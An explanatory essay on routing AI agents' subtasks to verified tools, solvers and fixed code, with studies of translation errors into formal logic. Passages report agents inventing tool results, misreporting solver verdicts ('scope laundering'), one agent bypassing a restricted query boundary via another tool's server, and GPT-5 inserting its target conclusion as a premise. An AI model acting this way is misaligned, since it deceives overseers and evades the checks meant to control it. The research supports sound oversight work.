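A mathematical theorem doesn't depend on a network or disk, so it is easier to see what must still be trusted when the checking works. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is roughly that a problem with many constraints that should all hold at once can be extremely hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026).

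The proof came with a version for Lean, a proof checker with the kind of small kernel described earlier. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the newly released proofs had yet been understood by any human. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward this proof for years, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

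Because the kernel accepted the proof, mathematicians can know that it is valid before they understand it, but they still have to read the statement it proves. A Lean tool called Comparator separates the two by keeping the statement in one file and the proof in another. According to its description on Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean software, acceptance guarantees that the proof establishes the same statement as the first file, uses only axioms from an approved list, and passes the kernel. The axiom list matters because a proof could otherwise assume its own conclusion. The guarantee depends on the kernel being correct and the tool's sandbox working. Readers still have to judge whether the first file states what mathematicians mean by the conjecture.

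This takes more than a glance, because the statement rests on definitions. In a unique game, each constraint links two unknowns, and choosing a value for one leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. The conjecture takes any two small positive numbers, ε and δ. It says that, if the unknowns have enough possible values, the following two cases are NP-hard to tell apart:

- some assignment satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the constraints;
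- no assignment satisfies more than a share δ.

"NP-hard" means that a program could convert any problem in a large class called NP into this one in reasonable (polynomial) time.

Suppose that a formal definition of NP-hard accidentally left out the time limit on the conversion program. The program could then take any amount of time to solve the original problem and output a ready-made game with the matching answer. The theorem would be almost trivial to prove, and the kernel would accept the proof. The error would be a single missing condition in a definition, far from the main theorem statement.

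A milder version of the problem occurred in November 2026, when a committee of physicists reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a basis of particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the object was Yang–Mills theory. A computer could check whether the proof was valid, but it took experts to notice that the theorem proved less than was announced. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

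The saving is still large, because a reader who only needs to know whether the Unique Games Conjecture is true can study the statement and its definitions and skip a very difficult proof. Where there is no formal version, somebody has to read the proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) notes that some results in the release have no formal version, and repeats OpenAI's warning that some of those "could have issues".

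Mathematicians can also check the formal statement more easily than an agent's overseers usually can. The conjecture is famous, so many specialists know exactly what it should say, and its statement needs review only once. An agent typically writes a new formal statement for each request, and errors in translating the request are common enough to need separate treatment.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes certificates for the exact computations around a language model. Each certificate comes with a list of assumptions about the model's part of the work. For the late fee, that list would include the terms the model took from the contract.

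Koomullil also measured how much a correct proof can leave out. In a test on practice files, an agent's actions had to meet written conditions that Lean checked. This system blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted and no legitimate deletions, while a simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The system missed the other third because the written conditions didn't cover them. A reviewer could see from the log which conditions to extend, which is more than they would learn from a model's unexplained mistake.

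### Ordinary tools that nobody has verified

Many of the tools that agents call are databases or web interfaces, through which a program requests data from another organization's computers. These tools rarely come with a proof or a certificate. Sending a subtask to one still helps, because the answer comes from a stored record and not from the model's memory. If the system keeps a log, a reviewer can also see the exact request and reply. The reply may still be wrong, because the record may be out of date or someone may have entered it incorrectly.

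These tools are also less deterministic than they seem. A database is deterministic only if its stored data counts as part of the input. An agent that asks for a customer's balance on Monday and Tuesday may get two different answers, both correct. The provider of a web interface can also change the program behind it without telling anyone, so a reviewer who repeats the request a month later may be testing a different tool.

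Ordinary software can still be very reliable. When Yang and colleagues tested LLVM on a million random programs, version 2.8 silently produced wrong code at a rate of only 0.0002%. But the rate had earlier risen from about 0.17% in version 2.2 to about 7.5% in version 2.4. A team that tested version 2.2 and then updated to 2.4 would have had a much worse compiler without any visible sign. A proof has to be redone when the code changes, which takes work, but a failed proof is at least a warning.

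Fonseca and colleagues counted protocol bugs in unverified systems including ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra, which store data for many web services. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells testing services, describes errors in programs that follow Raft, a published method for keeping copies of data in agreement. Raft has a formal specification, which Antithesis considers a great help in avoiding bugs, but programmers still had to write the code, and their assumptions were sometimes wrong.

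Overseers often check a language model by asking it the same question several times, which can expose an unstable answer. This doesn't work on a deterministic tool, because a faulty one returns the same wrong answer every time. Comparing the outputs of two independently written tools works better. Csmith finds compiler bugs this way, and Philipp's agents built two checkers for this reason. However, the comparison tests only the computation, not the input that the model wrote.

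## Which work can be routed, and when routing improves the result

An agent can route a subtask to a verified component only if someone can state the input exactly, the rule that turns the input into an answer stays the same from case to case, and a program can compute the answer in a reasonable time. Calculating the late fee meets these conditions once the agent has the principal, the rate and the period. Deciding whether to waive the fee for a loyal customer meets them only if the company first writes a rule for waivers. Winikoff adds that the organization also needs the expertise, time and money to build the component.

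Most kinds of work that agents do contain some parts that fit and some that don't.

| Work | What a component can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The whole calculation | Find the right numbers and formula |
| Scheduling | Find a roster that meets every constraint, or prove that none exists | Work out what the constraints are, or which one to relax |
| Database queries | Run the query, and reject one that names a missing field | Work out which records the user means |
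| Applying rules | Follow the conditions and exceptions in order | Decide whether the facts fit a vague term such as "reasonable delay" |
| Judgment | Enforce a limit, such as a maximum refund | Weigh the considerations |
| Writing | Check totals, dates and required clauses | Write the text |

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes production workflows as "almost always mixed" but doesn't measure the shares. Its test on 5,680 invoices suggests that people can easily overestimate how much of the work is exact. A program that used fixed text patterns and no model correctly extracted 20.3% of the key fields, such as the invoice number, date and total, while the model Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 80.0%. For currency amounts, the program's accuracy was only 9.2%. Calculating with an amount is exact work, but something must first find the right number, and these invoices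 were poor scans from hundreds of vendors with different layouts. When ordinary code ran the process and called the model only to read the fields, accuracy was again 80.0%.

### What is left to gain as models improve

Current designs draw heavily on a few research systems from around 2023. In PAL (Program-aided Language Models), the model wrote its reasoning as a program, and an ordinary interpreter ran it. SatLM and LINC each had the model translate questions for one kind of logic solver. Logic-LM could use several solvers, but its developers had to specify in advance which kind of reasoning a problem needed.

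Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, removed that requirement by letting the model choose among four solvers. They tested the system on a mix of problems from five collections, including logic puzzles and matching patients to clinical trials. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it got 92.1% right, compared with 75.1% for the best method without a solver. But on the FOLIO collection, the solver version did worse, at 69.1% against 76.0%. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of translating FOLIO's problems into first-order logic, which can express statements about "all" and "some".

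Stronger models have removed much of this gain on short problems. On the law-school questions, Kimi-K2.5 did equally well with and without a solver. But in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026) still found a large gain on long commercial contracts. Their company, Delos AI, has a model translate each contract once into a graph of conditions and formulas. A deterministic engine then runs the graph for every transaction. A small model, GPT-5 mini, only has to choose the relevant clauses, pass on the facts and report the result.

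This system got 99.5% right on 400 simulated transactions, 100 for each of four contracts. GPT-5.2, which reread the contract for each transaction and used extended reasoning, got 82.8%. In 71% of their errors, the models working alone applied a rule to the wrong quantity or case, such as using one weight class's rate for a shipment in another. They made hardly any arithmetic errors. Of GPT-5.2's 69 errors, 54 came from a single transport contract with 76 branches and price brackets.

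A verified calculator would have prevented almost none of these errors. The gain came from moving the branching rules into the program, so a company that routes only the arithmetic may be routing the part the model already does well. The company that built the system reported this result, and most of the difference depends on one contract. GPT-5.2 is also no longer a leading model, so the gap may be smaller today.

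Winikoff found similar errors in a much simpler setting, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 directed an imaginary rescue drone according to a written list of priorities. In six situations, GPT-5.2 made no mistakes and Claude made one. It kept the drone with an injured civilian, although the list gave priority to checking on a civilian the drone had just detected. Winikoff then reversed the list so that exploring always came first, and both models still told the drone to deliver food and water. Perhaps they chose the action that seemed sensible over the one the list required. A few lines of code can sort tasks by a fixed list, and would apply the listed order even if it seemed strange.

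Rule checks prevent only some failures. In Winikoff's airline test, a check that blocks forbidden actions would have caught two of the three policy errors, a cancellation and a change that the policy didn't allow. In the third, the agent didn't make a cancellation that the policy allowed, so there was no forbidden action to block. Two of the other failures were needless handovers to a human. *GURU* (2026) describes an agent system for engineering and operations in which a rules engine checks every consequential action. Removing the engine lowered compliance by 13 points, while removing either of two learned components lowered it more, by 18 and 23 points.

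### The same agent with and without the boundary

Most of these comparisons test a whole system against a model working alone. In *Symbolic Separation*, Davletiyarov, Khan and Bartolini (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the boundary between the model and the deterministic program. Their agent answers questions about 49.9 terabytes of records from a supercomputer, but its model never reads the raw data. Instead, the model writes a query for a *knowledge graph*, which records how jobs, machines and sensors relate to one another. A deterministic program rejects any query that names a type of object or relation that isn't in the graph's schema. In the comparison agent, the model queries the raw records and must work out how the tables fit together.

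The study reports that the boundary raised success from 43% to 86% on 14 tasks that each required finding data and then analyzing or plotting it, but the two figures come from different models. The table shows how many tasks each model completed under each design.

| Model | With the knowledge graph | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 12 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 14 | 6 of 14 |

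The boundary helped Qwen a great deal but hurt GPT-OSS. The total across both models was 15 of 28 with the graph and 8 of 28 without it, which still favors the split. But the study had too few tasks, and the two models' results differed too much, to predict whether a third model would gain or lose.

The two agents also differ in more than the boundary. The agent with the graph can correct its own queries, ask the user to clarify a request and export large results, while the other agent's retrieval tool can do none of these. A separate test of 75 retrieval questions roughly indicates how much these differences matter. The full system answered 66 correctly, the version without a graph answered 36, and an older system with the knowledge graph but without self-correction or clarifying questions answered 42. The graph alone may therefore explain only a small part of the gain, and Davletiyarov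 and colleagues credit most of the improvement to dividing the translation into specialized stages.

The check on queries stops the model from inventing a relation between two kinds of equipment. But the model can still query the power use of a whole machine when the user meant the graphics processor, because the records contain both.

### When a call costs more than it gains

Giving a model a calculator can make its answers worse. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant or confusing sentences to school-level word problems from GSM8K and tested three models on them. GPT-4.1-mini got 90.7% right by reasoning in ordinary language and 76.6% with a calculator. Qwen3-32B fell from 91.4% to 75.8%, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B from 85.4% to 52.1%. GPT-4.1-mini lost even more on the original problems, falling from 93.2% to 75.4%, so the added sentences don't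 explain the losses.

To find where the accuracy went, the researchers added the parts of tool use one at a time. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini:

| Condition | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 90.72% | |
| The prompt format for tool calls, but no tool | 86.76% | −3.96 |
| Calls to a dummy tool that does no calculation | 48.84% | −37.92 |
| Calls to a working calculator | 76.60% | +27.76 |

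The changes add up to a loss of 14.12 points. Zhang and colleagues call the harm from the format and the calling procedure the "tool-use tax". The 37.92 points probably overstate this tax, since a model that relies on a dummy calculator may do worse than one given no calculator. The 27.76 points would then overstate the calculator's benefit by the same amount, leaving the total loss unchanged.

The calculator's benefit was also mostly redundant. In 780 cases, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded with the working calculator and failed with the dummy, but it had already solved 744 of those by ordinary reasoning, so only 36 needed the calculator. The most common failure was stopping before the model had made enough successful calculations to solve the problem. One fix added a small program that could make the model continue and a step in which the model reviewed its work. Together, these closed about three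 quarters of the gap for Qwen3-4B but very little of it for GPT-4.1-mini.

None of these is a leading model, and school problems involve short sums that a model hardly needs help with. On questions that required searching documents, the loss was never more than 2.5 points. Newer models with more training in tool use may well lose less. A company would still have to test its own agent with and without the calculator to know whether the calculator helps.

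### Routing so that somebody can check the answer

Routing can improve accuracy, but that benefit shrinks as models improve. Routing also makes results easier to check, which would matter even if a model were always right, because the reviewer wouldn't know that it was. When the calculator works out the late fee, a log can record the inputs next to the result, and the reviewer can compare them with the contract. If a strong model writes down $720 without using the calculator, the reviewer has only the figure and the model's explanation, which may not describe how the model reached it.

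Peer and Stabinger's insurance agent shows how far these reasons can diverge. Before anyone corrected its rules, the agent was roughly as accurate as a model reasoning alone. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, it did better on travel claims (72.94% against 65.88%), about the same on electronics claims (74.00% against 73.13%) and worse on dental claims (88.64% against 91.5%). On the travel claims, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.50% alone, and the agent built on it scored 70.59%. A company that cared only about accuracy and had no time to correct the rules would have done better without the prover.

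When the prover finds that the policy covers a claim, it returns the rules and facts that were enough to prove it. A company can use these to decide which claims to send to a person, such as every claim whose proof relies on a serious injury. The formal rules can also be corrected. With the corrected rules, the agent beat Gemini 2.5 Pro working alone on the travel claims when it ran on any of four models, and came within a point of it (76.19%) when it ran on the much lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

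A company that routes for this reason can let the model reach an answer without using the component, then have ordinary software run the calculator and flag any disagreement. Winikoff suggests a similar arrangement for the airline, in which the model leads the conversation and a separate module checks the policy just before an action. This may avoid much of the tool-use tax, although something still has to supply the check with formal input.

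### Calls that are skipped, misdirected or invented

Routing can help only if the model sends the subtask to the component. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 records of three models working with files, spreadsheets and databases. One recurring failure was "tool use avoidance", in which the model guesses although it has a tool for the job. Some of the tasks are prone to this failure. One is to return particular numbered lines from a very long file. A model can't count the lines reliably, but a file-reading tool can fetch them. Another is to find the exact average age of the customers in a spreadsheet. No tool is labeled for that purpose, so the model has to choose to write and run a short program.

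Choosing between components seems to be easier, at least for large models. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o picked the expected solver 98.0% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 99.3%, while the small Llama-3.1-8B managed 76.8%. But each problem belonged to one of four known types, and the system always used a solver, so the figures don't measure how well a model judges whether to use one at all. Picking the expected solver also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Qwen-2.5-7B did so 97.7% of the time but got only 12.6% of the answers right, largely because it couldn't write valid input for the solvers.

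Routing can be the main weakness in a system that otherwise works well. Sójka and Kowalczyk's contract system made two errors in 400 transactions, neither of them in the engine. In one, the model chose the wrong clause, and in the other it left out some of the facts when it called the engine.

Models also make calls that don't match the tools or files they have. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs of coding agents and found at least one such call in 43.9% of all runs and in 32.3% of the successful ones. Some of these mistakes are easy to catch. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that software compare every call with the list of registered tools and the arguments each one accepts. This check rejects an invented tool name with an explicit error before anything runs, but it doesn't catch a well-formed call to the wrong tool.

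A model can also report a result from a tool that never ran, which is a silent and more troubling error. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tasks. The agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of cases, depending on the model. In a study of contracts, models also reported verdicts from a solver they hadn't run.

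Gurram traces much of the problem to the software around the model. A model would sometimes write a tool call and a final answer in the same output, making up the call's result. The software accepted the answer and ended the task without running the call. A developer can prevent this by stopping the model's output after each call, which is far easier than retraining the model.

In a sample of 100 tasks, most of the human annotators accepted eight answers from agents that had run no tool. The annotators had a description of each task but not the correct result, as many reviewers of an agent's work probably would. Scoring by simple text comparison had the same weakness. It gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.4%, while a program that checked the calls and their results gave the same answers 5.6%. To know whether a call happened, an overseer needs a log written by the software that runs the tools, not the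 model's own account.

An agent may also bypass the boundary. In one of Davletiyarov and colleagues' runs, an agent couldn't get data through the older knowledge-graph tool, so it searched the file system, found the unrestricted tool's server from a different test, and got the data there. The task counted as a partial success until the researchers inspected it by hand. If overseers rely on the boundary, the system has to block other routes, because an instruction to use the right tool won't always be enough.

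### Letting the model decide, or deciding in advance

Developers can avoid many routing errors by taking the routing decision away from the model. They can fix the order of the steps in ordinary code and call the model only where a step needs it. Or they can have a model write a program once, then check and reuse it.

| Who decides the steps | What can go wrong in routing | Cost in flexibility |
|---|---|---|
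| The model, during each task | The model can skip, misdirect or invent a call | Low, because the model can respond to requests that nobody foresaw |
| A programmer, in ordinary code | The programmer can choose the wrong steps, but every required call runs | An unusual case has to go to a person or wait for new code |
| A model, once, in a program that people check and reuse | The program can contain a mistake, which it then repeats in every case | A change in the rules requires a new program and new checks |

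*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for fixed steps using the example of fetching and summarizing eight web pages. A model controlling the task may fetch one page twice, forget another or stop too early, whereas a three-line loop will fetch all eight. The risk grows with the number of decisions. If a model makes each decision correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it makes 50 decisions without a mistake in about 61% of runs (0.99^50). At 99.9%, the figure is about 95%. A better model therefore helps a great deal, but it doesn't give the same guarantee as a loop.

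Qi and colleagues also built an agent that operates a computer through its screen, with ordinary code controlling the steps. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 86.8% of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark within 15 steps each. The benchmark's public ranking lists the same model at 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The researchers didn't run that second test themselves, so other differences between the two agents may account for part of the gap.

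For the late fee, fixed code would always send the calculation to the calculator. With the made-up rates used earlier, this would raise the routing rate from 0.98 to 1 and the chance of success from 0.875 to 0.92 × 0.97 = 0.892. The larger source of error, the model's reading of the contract, would not change. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) describes a similar division for regulated work. The language model rates a problem as minor, major or critical, and a critical rating requires a notice to the regulator. Code can ensure that the notice is sent after a critical rating, but it can't ensure that the model rates a critical problem correctly.

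Fixed steps don't necessarily make an agent's results repeatable either. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, summarize experiments by Dhage on agents doing regulated tasks. Forcing the choice of tool or limiting the agent to fixed states had mixed effects on whether repeated runs agreed. When software also checked the form of the agent's plan before any tool ran, most setups became fully reproducible. Mandl and colleagues would let the model vary its methods up to a checkpoint, which has preset conditions for passing and comes before any irreversible effect. For example, a company would need to control only the checks on a late-fee invoice before sending it, and could leave the drafting method to the agent.

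Fixed code requires somebody to know the right steps in advance. Qi and colleagues accept that a model may do better in charge of open-ended research or brainstorming. They also describe a compromise, in which the code prompts the model to choose the next stage and then runs one of several prepared branches. When nobody can foresee the steps of a search, the code can still limit how many steps the model takes and set the conditions for stopping.

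When programs are written in advance, reviewers can examine them before any real case arrives. In Trooskens and colleagues' system, a person specifies the workflow, and a model writes a short function that fits into code engineers have already tested. Software then checks the result for security flaws and syntax errors, runs it on test cases, and compares its outputs with known correct answers. The system produced a correct program for 384 of 400 tasks that required choosing a function and its inputs, and the comparison with known answers caught the other 16 before use. Somebody has to supply those answers, and for real work this could take much of the effort the system saves. After about 17 uses, the model had used less computing in total than a fresh model call for each case would have.

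In one of their examples, a system decides whether an insurer will pay for a type of drug for diabetes and weight loss. The model reads the patient's notes and extracts four facts: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, a blood-sugar measure, the body mass index (BMI), and whether other treatments have failed. Fixed code then approves the drug if the patient has diabetes, or if the BMI is at least 30 and other treatments have failed. If the blood-sugar value is impossible, the code sends the case to a person. But if the model misreads a BMI of 31 as 29, the code doesn't flag the error, because 29 is plausible, and it may wrongly refuse the drug. The reviewer can check the approval rule once for all patients, but the model may still misread any patient's notes.

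The late fee calculation could be divided in the same way. A program written for the contract would contain the rate of 1.5% per month and the rule for simple interest, and a reviewer could check both against the contract once. The model would then read only the amount and the dates from each invoice. That could save a lot of reading if the company sends many invoices under one contract. But if the program mistakenly applied the rate per year and the reviewer missed it, every customer under that contract would get a bill that was far too low.

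*Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) points out that an analyst can read, test and correct generated code, and that any error left in it is an ordinary programming error. This is an advantage over a model's unexplained answer, provided the analyst can tell what the code was supposed to do. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) tries to automate checking whether a program does what was intended, for workflows written in ordinary language. Deterministic checks confirm, for example, that every document a step needs will be available when the step runs. To find differences in meaning, language models work through sample cases using both the original text and the program, and the system compares the outcomes. These models are the same kind that wrote the program, so they could misread the text in the same way.

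The flexibility a company loses depends on how often its rules change. Sójka and Kowalczyk reduce this loss by translating only the amended clauses of a contract and storing the dates on which each version applies, so the engine uses the terms in force at the time of the transaction. This method doesn't help with requests that fall outside the program's specification. For those, Trooskens and colleagues recommend agents that plan their own steps, but such agents make routing errors that fixed code would have prevented.

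## Turning a request into formal input

Once the model has chosen a component, it has to write the input. For the late fee, it fills in an amount, a rate and a period. A typical mistake is entering the yearly rate, which led to the $60 fee. Solvers and proof checkers take formulas, so the model has to turn each relevant sentence into logic. A formula can follow the solver's syntax and still mean something different from the sentence.

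Suppose the contract says that the customer owes a late fee only if the company has sent a reminder. Let F stand for "the customer owes a late fee" and R for "the company has sent a reminder". The reminder is necessary for a fee but isn't enough to create one, so the faithful formula is

F → R (if there is a fee, there was a reminder).

A model that overlooks the word "only" reverses it:

R → F (if there was a reminder, there is a fee).

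Now the company sends a reminder, and the agent uses the solver to check whether the customer owes a fee. The solver tests whether a conclusion follows by searching for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If there is none, the conclusion follows.

| Formula | Solver's search | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|
| F → R | R can be true while F is false | The fee doesn't follow |
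| R → F | R makes F true, so F can't be false | The fee follows |

Both answers are correct for the formulas the solver received. A verified checker could even accept a certificate for the second answer, although the reversed formula misstates the contract. If the company never sent a reminder, the faithful formula protects the customer by ruling out a fee, but the reversed one allows it.

### Common errors

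*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts translation errors into mistranslations, omissions, fabrications and contradictions. The table applies these categories to contract terms and adds one for wrong units, which matter for numerical input.

| Error | What the contract means | What the formal input says |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | A fee requires a reminder | A reminder creates a fee |
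| Omitted condition | Customers who pay late owe interest | All customers owe interest |
| Wrong scope | If any invoice is overdue, deliveries stop | If every invoice is overdue, deliveries stop |
| Invented premise | Nothing about disputed invoices | Disputed invoices are exempt |
| Contradiction | The customer has paid one of two invoices | The same invoice is both paid and unpaid |
| Wrong units | 1.5% per month | 1.5% per year |

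The formulas for the two readings in the scope example can differ only in where a bracket closes. If the premises contradict each other, any statement follows from them, so the solver would confirm that the customer owes a fee and, if asked, that the customer doesn't.

A failed proof sometimes reveals an omitted condition. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from program verification, in which a counter j rises until it exceeds a limit m. The language model omitted the condition that j never goes above m + 1. It then inferred that since j is greater than m at the end, j must equal m + 1. A solver rejected this step because the stated conditions allowed j to be larger, and the model added the missing bound. This worked because the property to prove was already formal, which a contract clause isn't.

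### Translations that run and translations that are right

Researchers usually report two measures. The *execution rate* is the share of problems for which the system produces a translation that runs. *Accuracy among executable translations* is the share of those translations that lead to the right answer. For Logic-LM, these are the 32.6% and 60.0% given earlier.

Improving the first measure can leave the second behind. Ni and colleagues let GPT-4o repair its programs for the law-school questions using the solver's error messages, with one translation per question:

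| Repair rounds allowed | Programs that ran | Right answers among those | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 41.1% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 41.4% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 46.9% | 45.7% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 37.3% | 36.5% |

The drop after the third round may be partly chance, but more repairs don't guarantee better translations. The second measure doesn't quite capture faithfulness either, because a wrong formula can still lead to the right option on a multiple-choice test.

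*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly in formal mathematics. Models translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, and had to state each theorem but not prove it. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced a statement that Lean accepted as well-formed in 87.2% of cases, but two language-model judges agreed that it was faithful in only 57.7%. Three human reviewers examined the 67 statements that Lean had accepted but that the judges had not both found faithful, and a majority confirmed that 54 were wrong. At least 23.8% of all the translations therefore passed Lean's check but misstated the original theorem.

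One of these was about sets of matrices (square tables of numbers) that are closed under multiplication and inverses. The textbook assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse. The agent's version left out this assumption, and Lean's mathematical library assigns the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix that has none. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every stated condition, but the theorem is false for it.

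Lean's error messages helped the agent a great deal but also led to many of its silent errors. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 well-formed statements, and the judges accepted 45. With Lean's feedback alone, it wrote 203, and they accepted 127. The overseer gets almost three times as many good translations, but the number of well-formed statements that the judges rejected rises from 9 to 76. A long repair process is a useful warning, because when Lean's feedback was available, the judges accepted 82.9% of the results from runs of one or two steps and 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps.

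Newer models probably make far fewer of these errors than the GPT-5.2 agent. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had one attempt and no tools, and Lean accepted 94.3% and 96.0% of their statements, respectively. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rejected 54 of the accepted statements, but a review by two newer models classified only four of those as translation errors. That is 0.5% of GPT-6 Astra's accepted statements and 1.4% of Claude's. The true rates may be higher, because nobody reviewed the statements that GPT-5.2 passed, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

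Most requests to an agent, though, aren't written as precisely as textbook theorems. When a request is ambiguous, a better translator can't tell from the text alone which meaning the user intended.

### Contracts under strict logic

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested translation on real contracts, using ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a passage from an agreement with a statement and is labeled by whether the passage entails the statement, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The original labels reflect how people would ordinarily interpret the contract. Wang and colleagues relabeled 400 examples by the solver's standard, under which a statement follows only if the passage can't be true while the statement is false.

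This changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral. In one neutral example, the recipient may use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. This rules out purposes not stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and the passage doesn't say that it does. The researchers also wrote new versions of some statements that supplied or avoided the missing assumption, bringing the total to 610 examples.

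Two annotators trained in formal reasoning agreed on 81% of the labels. A logician settled their disagreements, most of which were about whether a statement was entailed or neutral. An accuracy score on this dataset therefore partly measures agreement with the logician on cases where trained people can reasonably disagree.

Five models translated the passages and statements into formulas. The solver Z3 then classified each pair using the formulas, and the model that wrote them separately classified the pair by reasoning over them. Each model also classified the pairs directly from the text.

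| Model | From the text | Model reasoning over the formulas | Z3 on the formulas | Unusable programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

With Z3, two of the models scored below the 48% they would have got by answering "neutral" every time. Writing formulas raised Claude's score by about 20 points when Claude then did the reasoning itself. For the other models, it made little difference or slightly lowered the score.

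Z3 did worse than the model's own reasoning in every row, but much of this comes from programs that still didn't work after three rounds of repair, which the study seems to count as wrong answers. Leaving them out would raise GPT-OSS from 60.3% to about 64%, almost level with its own reasoning. Claude's programs all ran in the end, so its 8.5-point gap needs another explanation. But the study's breakdown of Claude's wrong labels with Z3 adds up to only 12% of the examples, whereas an accuracy of 74.5% implies 25.5%. This discrepancy makes it hard to be confident about the size of Claude's gap, or even its direction.

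A more basic problem with the model's own score is that models often misreported the solver's result. The prompt told each model to classify by running the solver, but many answers presented "entailment" or "contradiction" as the solver's finding when Z3 had returned "neutral" for those formulas. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", and it occurred in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% with invalid inputs excluded). Some of these answers matched the dataset's labels and so raised the accuracy score, but an overseer would think the solver had confirmed a conclusion that came only from the model. The reverse mistake, missing a conclusion that Z3 had correctly found, was much rarer, at 0.7% to 4.4%.

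The models also invented premises. One passage only required a party to return materials on request, but the translation added rules about what the parties may do and which duties survive the end of the agreement. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it asked the models to write out the background assumptions of contract law.

### Whether the solver's caution is a fault

Claude wrongly classified a neutral statement as entailed in 3.9% of examples with Z3, 8.9% when it reasoned over the formulas, and 20.3% when it worked directly from the text. An overseer should worry about these errors most, because the system presents as certain something the contract doesn't establish. A "neutral" result at least gives the overseer a sign that something may be missing. In the example about the purpose of disclosure, most lawyers would fill in the missing assumption without noticing, and would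 be right unless that agreement never stated a purpose.

However, some of the caution comes from bad translation. The labels were already strict, so when Z3 returned "neutral" for a statement labeled as entailed, the passage contained enough information but the formula had lost it. This happened in 5.4% of examples for Claude and 21.5% for DeepSeek. Z3 returns "neutral" whether the contract or the translation left something out, so a person has to read the contract to find out which.

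Cautious answers also take up reviewers' time. By the strict labels, 48% of the examples are neutral, so even a perfect translation would leave nearly half of them undecided. Some of those statements are unrelated to the passage and need no follow-up, but the rest would go to a lawyer. A "neutral" answer is therefore of limited use unless the system can also name the assumption that would settle the question.

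### Whether models distort a formula to get a proof

A model that writes both the premises and the proof could make its task easier by changing the premises. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems. The models translated premises from English into Lean and then tried to prove whether a conclusion was true or false. In one condition, the models could choose the answer or report that it was uncertain. In others, they had to prove a specified answer, which was sometimes wrong, or report failure. Some of those prompts hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

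The models mostly didn't distort the premises. When they chose freely, 94–98% of their definite answers were correct. When they had to prove a specified answer, they reported failure in 40–76% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, classified the translation as faithful in 95 of 124 proofs of wrong answers, so most of these wrong answers had other causes, such as flawed problems. The hint raised the share of unfaithful translations among the wrong answers from 16.0% to 34.7%, but these percentages represent only 12 and 17 cases.

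The researchers then split the work between two calls to the model. The first wrote the premises, and the second had to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 added premises anyway in 107 of 909 runs, usually after a failed attempt at a proof. In 59 of the 105 cases that the judge classified, the added premise was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 added a premise only once, but it made its mistakes earlier, in the translation.

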